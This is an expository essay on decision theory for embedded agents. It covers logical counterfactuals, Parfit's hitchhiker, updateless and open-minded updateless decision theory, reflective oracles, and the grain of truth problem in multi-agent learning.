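Christiano's probabilities require a consistent theory, since an inconsistent one has no models to spread weights over. They are of no use to the agent whose sensor read 0 and whose theory now proves everything. The post about Lucy and Kurt starts from a proposal that does apply to such an agent. Much as Solomonoff weighted programs, it gives a proof of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), and it compares the proofs of a statement with the proofs of its negation:

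P(s) = (weight of all proofs of s) / (weight of all proofs of s or of not-s)

Suppose the shortest proof of "the sensor read 0" takes 20 bits, because the agent has just added it as an axiom, and the shortest proof of the opposite, which uses Löb's theorem, takes 30. Ignoring longer proofs, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favor of 0, so the agent assigns a probability of about 0.999 to the reading it saw. It can still tell the two readings apart even though it has kept its inconsistent theory. The exact probability depends on how the designer encodes proofs as bits, just as Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of computer.

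To deal with Kurt, the post also allows indirect evidence. A proof that s has a probability of at least 0.9 counts against any lower value but does not favor one higher value over another. If Lucy has no other evidence about s, she ends up with the whole interval from 0.9 to 1. A commenter objected that strong evidence for the existence of strong evidence need not itself be strong. The author replied that the strengths multiply, so evidence becomes weaker with each step. Another commenter suspected that the system would still run into Löb's theorem if the agent proved that some statement had probability 1, and the exchange did not settle the matter. One can compute an approximation by ignoring evidence above a certain length, but the computing time grows exponentially with that length.

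## Observations that the agent's own theory rules out

The trust axiom in the sensor example was false, but an agent whose theory contains only true statements may still have to reason about an observation that the theory rules out. The usual example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers to take it to town for $100, which it can pay only after they arrive. She predicts behavior well and drives on alone if she expects the agent not to pay. Suppose the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the agent.

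An agent that has reached town gains nothing by paying the driver $100, so causal decision theory, which ranks actions by their effects, advises it to keep the money. Evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good the news of them would be, gives the same advice because the agent already knows that it is in town. The driver expects both agents to keep the money and leaves them in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose a theory whose followers pay and therefore get the lift.

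### A refuser in town

Now suppose that the driver is never wrong, and that the agent knows its own program, which refuses to pay in town. The agent's theory contains the program and the driver's rule, which is to take the agent to town if and only if it would pay there. The trouble then arises in four steps:

1. From the program, the theory proves that the agent would refuse in town.
2. From this and the driver's rule, it proves that the agent never reaches town.
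3. The agent adds an observation, "I am in town", to its axioms.
4. The theory now proves both that the agent is in town and that it is not. It therefore proves every statement, including "if I pay, I will get a billion dollars".

A Bayesian agent with the same information gives "I am in town" probability zero, so Bayes's rule yields 0/0.

This matters even though no such agent ever arrives in town, because the driver has to work out what the agent would do there before she decides whether to take it. She might do this by running a copy of its program on the observation "I am in town". The copy then reasons from a contradiction, so its answer depends on which proof it finds first, and the driver bases her decision on that answer.

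*A different angle on UDT* gives a small example of how arbitrary such answers are. One program always outputs Low and earns 1, though Medium would have earned 2 and High 3. A second program tries to find the first program's best option by searching for a proof that some option earns 3, then 2, then 1. The first program provably never outputs Medium, so "if it outputs Medium, it earns 3" is provable, as is the same statement about High. The second program therefore returns High or Medium, whichever it checks first. The ordinary rules of logic are enough to produce the spurious proof for a program this simple, whereas the spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem relied on Löb's theorem.

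An agent that does not know its own program avoids the contradiction. If it thinks it is equally likely to be a payer or a refuser, it gives "I am in town" probability 1/2. When it arrives, it becomes certain that it is a payer. It then gives refusing probability zero, so it cannot condition on refusing. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) shows that this happens in any deterministic world that an agent can describe accurately enough, because every action except the one the agent will take has probability zero under that description.

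### A driver who makes rare mistakes

One repair is to pretend that the driver is slightly unreliable, which Chris Leong considers in his LessWrong post *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*. Suppose she draws a number from 1 to 10,000. If she draws 1, she takes the agent to town whatever she predicts, and otherwise she predicts perfectly. A refuser can now reach town, so the agent can condition on being there.

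| Policy | Chance of reaching town | Average value in the desert | Value once in town |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay | 1 | $999,900 | $999,900 |
| refuse | 1/10,000 | $100 | $1,000,000 |

Conditioning is now well defined, but it leads the agent to choose badly. In town, refusing is worth $100 more than paying, so an agent that conditions on being there will refuse. It therefore averages $100, when it could have had $999,900.

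If the driver takes a refuser to town with probability e, the policy of refusing is worth e × $1,000,000 on average. Paying is better if e is below 0.9999. As e approaches zero, so does the average value of refusing, and at e = 0 paying is worth $999,900 and refusing is worth nothing. In the last column of the table, by contrast, refusing is worth $1,000,000 in town for every positive e, however small, and its value is undefined at e = 0.

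Leong also objects to this repair because an agent may reasonably treat perfect and imperfect drivers differently. For example, an agent might pay only drivers who are never wrong. If a perfect driver asks what this agent would do with a slightly unreliable driver, she predicts a refusal and leaves behind an agent that would have paid her.

The result can also depend on where the small uncertainty comes from. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. Conditional on taking the best action, its hardware is faulty and it should pay a lot to have itself reset, so the best action may look worse than the poor one. The conditional probability is defined whenever the action has positive probability, but here it describes what happens after a rare accident, and the agent needs to know what the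 action would lead to in ordinary circumstances.

### Choosing a policy by the prior

An updateless agent avoids the division by using its prior to compare whole policies from the desert, then carrying out the best one. With a perfect driver, "pay in town" is worth $999,900 and "refuse in town" is worth nothing. The agent can calculate both values without conditioning on "I am in town".

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that this involves two changes. The agent chooses a rule for acting instead of a single action, and it stops conditioning on what it observes. The first change alone is not enough, because if the agent takes it as given that it is in town and then compares rules, the rule "refuse in town" still appears to be worth $100 more.

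The agent must also connect its policy to the driver's prediction, although its later action cannot cause that prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and driver to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work and one shows 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, the other will too, even though neither affects the other. Their agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function that the driver has also computed, and does not consider cases in which the driver's result differs from its own.

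Refusing to pay can also be the better response to an observation that the policy rules out. In a blackmail case from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher can release a computer virus that will cost a wealthy trading agent at least $150 million unless it pays $100 million within a day. The researcher would also lose money if the virus activated, so he releases it only if he is sure the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying costs less than refusing. But an agent whose policy is to refuse never receives the demand and loses nothing. This policy prevents a bad observation, unlike the hitchhiker's, which secures a good one.

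Conditioning can do harm even when there is no perfect predictor and no impossible observation. Demski and Garrabrant describe a game in which Alice draws a High or a Low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob does best by reporting his true probability. If Alice draws Low, showing the card reduces her loss to zero, so an Alice who conditions on her card will show it. But Bob can then infer that any hidden card is High, so she loses $1 whenever she draws one, or 50 cents per game on average. If she always hides her card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents every game. An updateless Alice hides her Low card because she still counts the games in which she might have drawn High.

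Some philosophers reply that such problems merely reward irrational people, and that one could equally well invent a predictor who gives money to those who choose the first option in alphabetical order. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this predictor would reward a method of deciding, whereas the predictors in their problems respond only to the action, which any agent could take. This is a good answer for an agent still in the desert. It is less convincing to an agent already in town, who can agree that payers do better and still ask what they would gain by paying the $100 now.

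### Inputs instead of facts

The updateless agent's policy must contain an entry for "I am in town" even if the agent would refuse to pay and so will never be there. The meaning of such an entry is unclear, and Leong asks how anyone could commit to not paying in a situation that the commitment makes impossible. All contradictory situations are also logically equivalent, so an agent that reasoned from the situation itself would have to respond to all of them the same way.

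Leong solves this by separating what an agent receives from what is true. Any program can take a sequence of observations, such as "desert, then town", as input, even if the world could never produce that sequence. A first procedure turns the input into a numerical label for a description of the world. A second procedure, the agent's decision algorithm, takes the label and returns an action. Because the algorithm receives a number instead of a set of statements, it has no contradiction to reason from. Given the label for "in town", the refuser's algorithm returns "don't pay". The driver is defined as predicting that output, and she is a perfect predictor if she always gets it right.

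In the discussion, Leong adds that every real program does something with any input, even if it only crashes. He prefers this approach to a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything, because there are several such logics and many agents could not use any of them.

This gives the driver something definite to predict, but does not by itself make the agent's response sensible. Suppose an agent receives the input, turns it back into the statement "I am in town" and adds that statement to a theory that already refutes it. The driver can still predict the agent's output, but that output may rest on a spurious proof. The designer has to keep the input from becoming an axiom, as in an updateless agent. Leong noticed this similarity when he reread the description of updateless decision theory. He concluded that his main contribution was to make explicit that the theory's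 policies include entries for observations that would be contradictory for the agent that has them.

In a comment on the post, Vladimir Nesov, who had earlier described agents that search for proofs about their actions, disputed the step from "I am in this situation" to "this situation is possible". He argued that an agent in an impossible situation cannot tell that it is impossible unless something there reveals it, so an agent that always assumes its situation is possible will make mistakes. These mistakes can matter because a predictor in a possible situation may be asking what the agent would do in an impossible one. Nesov also thought it misleading to call the question about impossible situations meaningless, since Leong's inputs provide a way to answer it. Leong replied that he had meant only that all such situations are logically equivalent.

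In Nesov's own method, the agent first finds every place in the world that depends on its decision, including the driver's prediction, and cuts itself out of all of them, leaving a description of the world with holes. It then fills the holes with one policy after another and compares the results. No contradiction arises, because the program that would have contradicted the policy is no longer in the description. A perfect predictor is easy to handle because its prediction is just another hole, but a predictor too weak to reproduce the agent's reasoning is harder.

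Finding the right holes is difficult. If the agent will in fact answer "no", then its decision is equivalent to every other "no" in the world, including one on a scrap of paper. An agent that cut out all of these would think it could change the writing on the paper by answering "yes". Nesov considered this the main problem with his method. Leong also doubted that the method explained which property of an actual hitchhiker makes the driver leave them behind.

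### Source code that depends on the policy

Jessica Taylor proposed changing a different part of the description. Suppose a robot learns that its source code is A and then goes left. Later it runs A on its earlier observations and gets the output "left". To consider what would have happened if it had gone right, the robot seems to need a world in which A outputs "right" for those same observations, which is logically impossible.

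Taylor answers that if the robot had acted differently, it would have had different code, B, and would never have observed that its code was A. The alternative world is then consistent. It only requires that the programmers wrote different code, which may in turn require earlier events to have been different. Similarly, a hitchhiker who refused to pay in town would have a different program, and the driver would read it and drive on without the hitchhiker. The agent needs no chicken rule, because a proof that A goes left implies nothing about what would happen if the code were B.

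This drops the usual assumption that an observation can depend only on earlier actions. When the robot looks up its own code, what it sees now depends on its entire policy, including what it would do later. Infra-Bayesianism, which works with sets of probabilities, is another approach to worlds that depend on an agent's policy.

A commenter objected that the nearest world with different code may differ from the real one in too many ways. Suppose the robot has faced the same choice many times, and going left has always earned a reward of 10 and going right a reward of 5. A program that would still go right would be strange, and it might be most likely to exist in a strange world where the reward for going right is 100. The robot would then go right because of the rewards in a world other than its own. Taylor replied that keeping the code fixed requires an even stranger supposition, that a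 program built to maximise reward would take the smaller amount. Taylor acknowledged that the proposal was not yet a worked-out theory. Its advantage was that nothing so far suggested that its alternative worlds had to be contradictory, whereas worlds in which A does what A does not do are certainly contradictory.

### What the prior must already contain

Demski and Garrabrant consider updateless choice elegant but say it makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every possible situation. The number of policies is one obstacle. An agent that receives ten binary observations and then chooses between two actions has 1,024 possible histories and 2^1024 policies, or more than 10^308.

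A worse obstacle is that the prior always matters. An agent that conditions can start with poor probabilities and let evidence correct them. An updateless agent also responds to evidence, since its policy can prescribe different actions after different observations, but it still gives weight to worlds that the evidence has excluded. Abram Demski illustrates this in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* with a version of counterfactual mugging, a problem equivalent to Alice's card game. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

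Now suppose the coin lands tails and Omega returns every week to make the same request about the same toss. The calculation is unchanged, so the agent pays $100 a week forever for the sake of a world where the coin landed heads. Demski expects that many readers who would happily pay the first time will have doubts by the hundredth week.

His second example is Lizard World. An agent's prior gives probability 1/2 to its ending up among lizards who reward agents for conditioning on what they observe, even in other worlds. The agent instead finds itself on Earth. If the lizards' reward is large enough, the agent's policy is to act on Earth as a conditioning agent would, so it refuses to pay Omega. An agent needs a broad prior, such as Solomonoff's, to learn about an unfamiliar world, and a broad prior includes many worlds like Lizard World. When philosophers say that updateless agents pay Omega,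 they assume that no such world affects the decision.

Demski considers making the agent update after a delay. It would choose its policy using a prior conditioned on everything observed up to some earlier date, and that date would move forward without limit. The agent could then pay Omega on new coins but would eventually stop paying on the old one. The standard objection is that an agent that knows it will update has a reason to rewrite itself so that it won't. Demski answers that nobody has proved that updateless agents wouldn't rewrite themselves too, and that one with a poor prior might do so out of ignorance. He also appeals to the reflection principle, and adds that an agent may lack the computing power to plan for every form its later beliefs might take.

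### Thin logical priors

Omega could use a digit of π instead of a coin. Before calculating the digit, an agent may assign probability 1/2 to its being even, and it has the same reason to pay as it did with the coin. Once it has calculated the digit, it knows that the other outcome was never possible. To be updateless about this, it needs a prior that keeps giving weight to a statement of arithmetic even after the agent has learned that it is false.

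In *Open problem*, Benson-Tilsen asks whether any such prior exists. Sensor readings are easy to keep out of a prior because they come from outside, but the results of computations are harder to exclude, since a program has to do some mathematics to work out the prior at all. If it refines its probabilities by computing for longer, it may learn the digit of π along the way. Worlds in which the digit is different then lose their weight without the agent conditioning on anything. The agent's earlier and later versions now disagree about which worlds matter, so the earlier one has a reason to restrict what the later one can do.

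Benson-Tilsen calls the missing piece a "thin" logical prior. Computing it more precisely should not bring in new mathematical facts, but the prior should be good enough to predict the consequences of various policies. The agent should also be able to use the results of later computations when it acts. A "small" prior, by contrast, is a finite set of beliefs that the agent computes once and then uses to decide which computations to run next. An agent with a small prior would probably have no reason to rewrite itself, but one could say little else about it. It would do whatever seemed best at one early moment. Some mathematics may be built in from the start, and Omega could not exploit the agent's knowledge of it.

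Logical inductors do not meet these requirements. Their probabilities are prices set by the trades of many simple programs. Over time these programs calculate digits of π, and the prices come to reflect the results. Once a computation has returned 0, there is no sensible way to get from the inductor what it would have believed if the result had been 1. A commenter on the problem thought this hidden learning was important but preferred to study it as a question about belief, without involving decisions.

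*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, a 2025 criticism, doubts that this kind of prior is desirable. It accepts that consistency is a good standard for beliefs, and that reasonable priors will eventually agree if agents condition on enough evidence. But an updateless agent can't rely on this agreement, because honoring every commitment it would have made at the beginning means reasoning from a time when it knew almost nothing, and perhaps from before it existed. If it is also updateless about mathematics, it may follow a foolish strategy forever because it was once wrong about a theorem.

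The essay's alternative is an agent that chooses commitments using everything it currently knows. Such an agent will pay the driver if it thought about the desert before it got there. But the author concedes that an agent free to rewrite itself from its first moment might make commitments then, when it knows just as little. Its commitments about mathematics might be safer if it has to do a lot of mathematics before it sees any reason to commit itself, but this only reduces the problem. The author admits that the whole scheme feels makeshift.

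### Possibilities the agent had not considered

So far, the agent's prior has assigned a probability to every observation, though sometimes that probability was zero. An agent can also fail to think of a possibility at all, as with the rain sensor's blank display. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what should happen to a policy when the agent later becomes aware of something that would have changed it.

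Their example is a game of Chicken, in which each of two drivers can swerve or keep going. Alice's opponent moves first, but he predicts her policy perfectly and makes his best response to it. If he keeps going, Alice loses 1 by swerving and 10 by crashing. If he swerves, she keeps going and loses nothing. Alice therefore adopts the policy of never swerving and is certain that her opponent will swerve.

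Alice's opponent keeps going, which her theory had ruled out. This makes her think of a crazy opponent, one who never swerves whatever he predicts. If she should have given probability c to meeting one, then a plan of never swerving would have lost her 10c on average, since she crashes only if her opponent is crazy. A plan of swerving when he keeps going loses her 1 against either kind of opponent, because a normal one would predict the swerve and keep going. She should therefore have planned to swerve if c is more than 1/10.

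A closed-minded agent sticks to its original plan. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have started with, given the possibilities it now knows of. It then follows the policy that is best under that prior, among those that match what it has already done. If Alice settles on c = 1/2, never swerving has an average loss of 5, so she swerves. This is not conditioning, because her old prior gave no probability to a crazy opponent. Nor is she simply reacting to the car in front of her, because if c were 1/20, she would still refuse to swerve, even though a car that keeps coming would then certainly hit her.

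But a normal opponent can exploit this. If he predicts that Alice will swerve once she thinks of crazy drivers, he keeps going to make her think of them. She loses 1 to an opponent who would have given way to a closed-minded driver. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always follow the policy that is best under its revised prior and also be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer following the best policy, because if Alice endorses her revised prior, she has to admit that crazy opponents may be common enough to justify the loss.

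In the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, a commenter suspected that the approach conflicts with conservation of expected evidence. A co-author saw no reason why an open-minded agent should violate the version of that principle suited to growing awareness. The ordinary version requires a list of possible posteriors, which Alice could not have made.

Much depends on how she arrives at c. Under one popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, the agent keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the possibilities it already knew about. If Alice thought rain twice as likely as snow, she should still think so after crazy drivers occur to her. The rule does not determine how probable crazy drivers are, and critics note that a new possibility can also change the relative probabilities of the old ones. *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* (2022) tries to settle the matter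 with the arguments that philosophers use to defend conditioning. These arguments all support the same rule for new evidence, but they support several different rules for new possibilities, some of which seem too weak and others too strong.

De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, disagrees that Bayesians need a new rule. Many philosophers assume that ordinary Bayesianism could handle unforeseen possibilities only with a catch-all entry like "anything else", which they consider defective. She rejects that argument and defends what she calls the refinement view, on which growing awareness divides possibilities that the agent already had. On this view, Alice would have had some probability for "my opponent keeps going" from the beginning, and would only have failed to separate the reasons he might have for it. But her original plan gave that observation probability zero, and dividing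 that zero among his possible reasons would not have told her whether to swerve.

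## Oracles that can answer questions about themselves, from 2015

In the game of Chicken, Alice gave probability zero to the move her opponent then made. A broader prior over opponents would have prevented this, but such a prior is hard to construct when the opponent also has a prior over her. AIXI's prior includes every computable opponent but still gives probability zero to a second AIXI. In 2015 three researchers described a hypothetical device, the reflective oracle, that lets an agent hold a prior over worlds containing other agents with the same prior.

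### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer asked when players who start without knowing each other's strategies will learn to predict each other. Their players repeat one game forever. Each knows its own payoffs, sees every move, has a prior over the others' strategies, and maximizes its expected payoff given the moves so far. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play eventually gets arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. The proof requires each prior to contain a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually follow.

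This is hard to arrange because those strategies are best replies to priors. If every prior covers only a certain class of strategies, the best reply to such a prior may lie outside the class, in which case the other players have given it probability zero. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best replies to priors over that class.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example of a small class of strategies that contains a best response to any prior over the class. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. For each round t, the class contains a strategy that cooperates until round t or until the other player defects, and defects forever afterwards. It also contains the strategy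 that never defects first. A player with any prior over these strategies does best to cooperate until the other seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect for good, which is again a strategy in the class.

This no longer holds if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Suppose a patient player knows that it faces tit-for-tat and has just suffered one round of punishment for a defection. It does best to cooperate again, but every strategy in the enlarged class would defect. Before 2015, game theorists knew of only toy classes with a grain of truth, and had proved that no class could combine certain attractive properties.

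### Programs that simulate each other

In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs with unlimited computing power, and each has a copy of the other's code. If each tries to predict its opponent by running the opponent's code, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, and neither ever makes a move. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) compares this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to find the poisoned cup by asking what Westley thinks Vizzini will think.

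Better prediction would not help. If the first player is certain to show heads, the second will predict this and show tails, and the first will predict that and show tails instead. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) add in *Reflective Oracles* that a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether an ordinary program will ever halt, would not help the players either, because it cannot in general predict programs that use the same device.

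Game theory's usual answer is that each player should toss a fair coin. But game theory treats players as special objects that the description of a game must list one by one. Fallenstein and her co-authors wanted an agent to treat its opponents as ordinary parts of the world, like rocks and clouds, and still reach the same answer.

### An oracle that may answer at random

A program can consult an oracle in the middle of a calculation. A query to a reflective oracle names a program M, which may toss coins and may itself consult the oracle, and a fraction p from 0 to 1. If M always halts with output 0 or 1, the oracle has to follow two rules:

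- if M outputs 1 with probability above p, the answer is 1
- if M outputs 1 with probability below p, the answer is 0

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random, with any odds. It makes a fresh random choice each time.

Suppose the device from the first section consults the oracle instead of reading the agent's forecast. It asks whether the light comes on with probability above 1/2, then switches the light on if the answer is 0 and leaves it off if the answer is 1. If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer 1, and the light would never come on. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer 0, and the light would always come on. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability is exactly 1/2, and the oracle answers 0 or 1 with equal chance. An agent that forecasts 1/2 is right, and it can condition on whatever it sees.

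The original device made every forecast wrong because it compared the exact probability with 1/2. The new device never receives the exact probability. It can narrow the probability down to any precision by trying different thresholds, but when the probability equals the threshold, the oracle answers at random.

The oracle also handles a case in which the 2013 scheme of Christiano and his co-authors failed. In that case, a device switched the light on whenever the light's probability was below 1, and the agent was certain that the light would come on, but it stayed off. Suppose the device instead asks the oracle whether the probability is above 1, and switches the light on if the answer is 0. If the oracle had any chance of answering 1, the light would sometimes stay off, so its probability would be below 1 and the second rule would require the answer 0. The oracle therefore always answers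 0, the light always comes on, and a forecast of 1 is correct.

### Why such an oracle exists

The oracle has to follow its rules for all programs at once, including programs whose queries refer to each other in a circle. The existence proof starts with two lists of guesses, one for the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query and one for the probability that each program outputs 1. It then revises each list using the other.

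The chance for a query about M and p becomes 1 if M's guessed probability is above p, 0 if it is below, and any number from 0 to 1 if they are equal. A program's new probability comes from its next step only. If that step is an ordinary calculation, the probability becomes the guess for the state the program reaches. If the step is a coin toss, it becomes the average of the guesses for the two possible next states. If the program consults the oracle, the average is weighted by the guessed chances of the two answers. If the program halts, the probability is 0 or 1, depending on its output.

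A pair of lists describes a reflective oracle if it is one of its own permitted revisions. In the light example, a guess of 0.4 is revised so that the oracle never answers 1, which raises the probability of light to 1. The next revision makes the oracle always answer 1, which lowers the probability of light to 0. Only 1/2 for both can stay unchanged under revision. Kakutani's theorem, which was also used to obtain the probabilities in the 2013 scheme, guarantees that such a pair exists for all programs together. Fallenstein and colleagues use a version that Ky Fan extended to infinitely many dimensions in 1952. The theorem applies because the oracle may answer at random when a probability equals the threshold, which allows every value between 0 and 1 at the point where the chance of answering 1 would otherwise jump.

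This proof gives no method for finding the oracle, but there is a more elementary construction for a finite set of queries. It requires that the programs in the set consult the oracle only about queries in the set, and at most B times each. For n queries, Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game with n × (2B + 1) players, and any Nash equilibrium of that game gives the oracle's answers. For the light, the game has three players. The first player's choice is the oracle's answer, the second copies the first, and the third plays a variant of Matching Pennies against the second, which makes the copy exact.

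### Agents that play an equilibrium

An agent with two actions, 0 and 1, can choose between them with a single query. Let u(0) and u(1) be the expected utilities of the actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent refers the oracle to a program E that simulates both actions and outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2

E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent asks the oracle whether that probability is above 1/2 and takes the answer as its action. For example, suppose action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15, which scale to utilities of 1 and 0.75. E then outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers 0, and the agent takes action 0 and earns $20.

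If an agent's actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random. The agent does equally well either way, but the choice can matter to its opponent. In Matching Pennies, each agent's program E simulates the whole game, including the other agent, which consults the oracle about its own E. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium of any such game. Here both agents are indifferent between heads and tails, and the oracle breaks each tie with a fair coin. Neither agent needs a list of players, because the opponent is part of the program that describes the world.

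### A prior that contains the agents who use it

Solomonoff's prior is too complex to be one of its own hypotheses. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains why an ordinary oracle, one that never answers at random, doesn't solve this problem. A strong enough ordinary oracle would let programs calculate Solomonoff's predictions. But if the hypotheses can also use that oracle, the best predictor for the larger set of hypotheses needs an even stronger one, and the same problem recurs with each stronger oracle.

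An agent with a reflective oracle can use all the programs that consult the oracle as its hypotheses. Each program takes the observations so far and outputs the next symbol. As in Solomonoff's prior, some of these programs run forever without an output, but the oracle's rules cover them too. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise never halts, the oracle must answer every query about it as if the probability of 1 were some fixed number from 0.5 to 0.7. An agent can find this number by asking whether it is above 1/2, then above 3/4 or 1/4, halving the range each time. The probabilities of 0 and 1 then add up to one for every program.

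The prior is again an average weighted towards shorter programs, and to make a prediction the agent must divide by the probability this average gives to the observations so far. The usual weights add up to less than one, and a program can approximate the average only from below, which is not accurate enough to divide by. Leike and colleagues solve this with a program that consults the oracle about its own probabilities for the shorter history and divides by the result. Each prediction depends only on earlier ones, so the reasoning is not circular. The predictor is therefore a program that uses the oracle, which makes it one of the hypotheses it averages over.

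Putnam's diagonal program, which outputs whichever symbol the predictor gives the lower probability, is now a hypothesis too. Suppose its shortest description is 50 bits long. The prior's total loss then exceeds the program's by at most 50 bits. On any day when the forecast differs from 1/2, the program gives its output probability 1 and loses nothing, while the prior loses more than one bit. On the remaining days, the prior does no better than the program on average. So the forecast differs from 1/2 on at most 50 days, on average. After the last such day, the agent always forecasts 1/2, and the oracle's random answers determine what the agent sees.

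Leike and colleagues' central theorem extends this to agents that choose actions. For every prior over this class whose weights a program can approximate from below, at least one best policy is itself a program that uses the oracle. This program queries the oracle to compare the values of its actions, as in Matching Pennies. There is also a best policy that never randomises, but usually no program in the class can carry it out, because no program can tell an exact tie from a very small difference. Since agents can follow best policies that are programs using the oracle, a world containing several such agents is among each agent's hypotheses, and each agent has a grain of truth. The class also includes every computable policy, such as tit-for-tat.

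### Rules that cover only some observations

Kusum can also show that the predictor learns a rule about part of what it observes, because a hypothesis may consult the predictor. Suppose every second symbol repeats the one before it, and the others follow no rule. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed in 2011 that Solomonoff's prior can fail to learn this unless it is rescaled, because an adversary can use the prior's predictions to choose the symbols that follow no rule. Kusum compares the new predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. Both have the same loss on the symbols that follow no rule, so the bound on the difference in their losses limits the predictor's errors on the repeated symbols.

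The result also covers rules that give only a range for a probability, such as "between 0.2 and 0.4". If the rule's description and a fixed overhead total 30 bits, the forecast should fall outside the range by more than 0.1 at most about 1,040 times on average, however long the sequence is.

Kusum proves a form of calibration that holds on every sequence, even one chosen by an adversary who can read the forecasts. It measures the frequency of 1s on days when the forecast lies in a given range, with less weight on forecasts near the ends. If the total weight grows without limit, this frequency approaches the range. Applied to the original light, whose device reads the exact forecast, this kind of result implies that the forecasts converge to 1/2. The light comes on after every forecast below 0.49, so there can be only finitely many such forecasts. The same argument applies to forecasts above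 0.51 and to any smaller margin. The agent still fails the stricter test from the first section, which sorts the days at exactly 1/2, because Kusum's proof requires weights that change gradually.

### Why a grain of truth is not enough

An agent with a grain of truth learns to predict what follows from its own policy, but it may never learn what would follow from another policy, because it may never try one. Leike and colleagues imagine two agents that play Matching Pennies forever without knowing the game or even that there is another player. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads, so the coins match and the first wins in two rounds out of three. If the other agent's policy stayed the same, the first could win every round by always showing heads, and the second could do so by repeating tails, tails, heads.

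Neither agent changes its policy, because each has what the paper calls a dogmatic prior, which gives very high probability to a world where any departure from the current policy leads to zero reward forever. The prior also gives the true world positive probability, and the agent's forecasts of its own rewards become accurate. But while the agent keeps to its policy, it sees the same things in both worlds, so no observation is ever evidence against the zero-reward world. Kalai and Lehrer's players avoid this problem because they know the rules of their game.

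Leike and colleagues therefore turn to Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, updates its probabilities on what it has seen, and draws again. Each stretch must be long enough to cover nearly all of the discounted future reward. If the agent values each step's reward at 90% of the previous step's, 44 steps cover 99% of the total. Eventually the agent draws a hypothesis under which a different policy does better, and tries that policy.

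If all the agents use Thompson sampling over the worlds that programs with the oracle can describe, they converge to equilibrium even when none of them knows the game. More exactly, for any positive margin, the probability that an agent's policy comes within that margin of the best reply to the others approaches 1. The proofs for several agents are in Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

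The guarantee compares the agent's policy with the best one available from its current situation. An agent that has lost all future reward through an experiment still meets this standard, since no policy would do better from then on. The agents also learn nothing about situations that never arise, so they may be badly wrong about how other agents would respond to a move that nobody makes.

### Known and unknown games

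Leike and colleagues also claimed in their 2016 paper that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem followed immediately for Bayesian agents in a known game. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of that paper's three authors, say that it neither formulated that problem quite correctly nor proved a solution. The 2016 paper also claimed, wrongly, that the players must know that the others are Bayesian.

Their own proof constructs a single policy, among those that programs with the oracle can carry out, that gives every sequence of moves at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other such policy gives it. Each player uses this policy to forecast every opponent and plays a best reply to that forecast. With probability 1, play in any repeated game with computable payoffs then closely resembles an approximate equilibrium from some time onward. In Matching Pennies, players who care mainly about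 the next round eventually show heads about half the time.

Wyeth and colleagues find this surprising because a Bayesian never needs to randomise. In rock, paper, scissors, someone who has often seen an opponent choose rock will naturally choose paper. The players learn to mix all three moves evenly, although the assumptions include no rule to do so.

For unknown games, the paper allows any computable game with finitely many players. The players move at the same time and have their own observations and rewards, and the game need not repeat. Players need not know how many opponents they have, or that they have any. Thompson sampling again leads to equilibrium, but the weights in the prior must add up to one, since otherwise a draw may fail to produce a hypothesis. The usual weights based on program length do not add up to one. The paper also applies its class to an agent that predicts its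 own actions.

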